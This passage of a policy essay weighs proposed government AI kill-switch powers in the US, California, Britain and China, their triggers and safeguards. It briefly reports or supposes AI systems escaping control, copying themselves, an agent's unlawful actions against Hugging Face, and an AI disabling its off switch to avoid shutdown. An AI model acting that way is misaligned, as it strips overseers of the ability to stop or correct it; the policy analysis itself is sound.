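California may act first. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January. Approving the independent organisations that are supposed to test the switch will take longer, because the state has until May 2027 just to publish the criteria.

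In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel backed an amendment to create an emergency power over AI, but *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reported in September that the government had rejected calls for a kill switch. The quotation in that headline refers to superintelligences created in the United States, and it is partly right, because a British minister cannot switch off a data centre in Texas. But a British power could still stop copies running on British servers, and a government that expects the worst systems to come from abroad has a reason to want at least that.

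The proposal for China focuses more on preparation than on shutdown. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a paper from November 2025, explains that Chinese authorities are extending the country's emergency framework to advanced AI. The framework has four phases: prevention, warning, response and recovery. For the first two, the paper recommends safety policies like those some AI companies already publish. Developers would agree in advance which safeguards each test result requires, then test models for dangerous capabilities before release. Unlike the American bill, these measures would address a danger before it begins. But the plan is for controlling AI, so a country that adopted it would still need separate rules to control the officials who declare the emergency.

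### Unclear triggers and permanent readiness

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argue that lawmakers want kill switches without having settled who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. This criticism is only partly fair to the Lieu–Moran bill, which clearly names the official who decides. The bill is much vaguer about when a shutdown would be justified, because it puts ten deaths and a single concealed "intention" in the same category.

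Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, written for risk managers, adds a practical objection. The California and federal proposals assume somebody can recognise an imminent catastrophe, but officials also need to know what evidence is enough to act on and whether the shutdown procedure has ever worked in a test. Regular drills would help with both problems. A department that ran a mock emergency every year would find out which companies it could reach at night, and its staff would practise rejecting warnings that were too weak.

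Kevin Frazier (2026) makes a broader objection in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, a post for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He warns that fear of an AI catastrophe may lead state and federal officials to treat emergency powers as normal before any emergency has happened. Even a carefully limited statute could contribute to this, because an official with a ready-made power will be tempted to find uses for it. Public opinion may not restrain officials. Klaassen and Frazier cite a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity.

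The sponsors' best reply is that the government has already shut down two models without such a statute, so refusing to legislate would leave the power in a trade law with fewer safeguards. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, also argues that the emergency is not hypothetical, because what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face would be a felony if a person had done it. It cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported requiring companies to keep a working off switch. Because that question was about companies' ability to stop their own systems, the poll is weaker evidence that voters want a cabinet secretary to be able to order a shutdown with no end date.

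The reply about the June order is persuasive, but only as an argument for a statute that replaces the improvised power. If a bill adds a second power and leaves the first in place, officials can choose whichever restricts them less, as the South African government could in 2020.

### Is the switch itself a target?

Some security writers oppose even a well-drafted power because they think an off switch would make AI systems less safe. CyberScoop compares it to the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt communications while guaranteeing the government access. Researchers found a serious flaw in the access mechanism a year later. If banks, power grids and water systems come to depend on AI agents, an attacker who gained control of the switch could disrupt all of them at once. CyberScoop also predicts that foreign governments will avoid American AI if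 Washington can turn it off.

The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the Clipper Chip gave the government its own access to encrypted messages, whereas the Lieu–Moran bill would have the government order a company's staff to act. A company that hosts its own model can normally turn it off already, as Anthropic did within hours in June. CyberScoop also concedes that the chip threatened the secrecy of messages, while a kill switch threatens the availability of a service.

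Some risk remains because a switch that works quickly on every copy of a model is more dangerous in the wrong hands than a slow process involving many people. An AI system trying to avoid shutdown might also try to disable the switch. Companies could keep the switch off networks the AI can reach and require two senior employees to approve its use. They could also build narrower switches. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that stopping one malicious user may require only blocking an address or account, while an escaped agent may justify a much broader response.

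A hasty shutdown could also do harm with no attacker involved. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that a kill switch would itself bring about a catastrophe. That exaggerates the danger of shutting down most of today's chatbots, but switching off an AI system that managed air traffic might kill people if there were no backup. The bill partly addresses this risk, because the department would have to consider requiring companies to be able to move essential services to a backup or an earlier version of the model.

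Supporters also dispute that a switch would hold the industry back. In a statement that Lieu's office published, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, said that "brakes are the reason cars go fast" and predicted that companies able to stop their agents would win more customers. This may be true of a switch that the company controls. But foreign customers are more likely to worry about who else can use it, and clear limits on the government's power would reassure them more than the switch itself would.

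### An order that ends by itself

Congress could correct most of the bill's omissions without slowing the first response. In variant 1, the Secretary could still order the shutdown on the night of the institute's report. Within 24 hours, an independent panel would examine the evidence and report on whether the system had copied itself. The order would lapse after seven days unless the government persuaded a court to extend it for 30 days. The court would have technical advisers and access to the secret evidence. Each later extension would require new evidence. The order would also list the conditions under which the company could restart the model. After 90 days, only Congress could extend the order.

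Dangers that have not yet begun need a different procedure. If testers predict that a model will escape after its release on Friday, the government usually has time to go to a judge before the release. It could ask for a pause of up to 14 days, the usual limit for an urgent order that an American federal judge issues without hearing the other side. A second laboratory could repeat the tests during the pause. If its results did not support the warning, the pause would end, and the company could release the model without having to win a lawsuit first.
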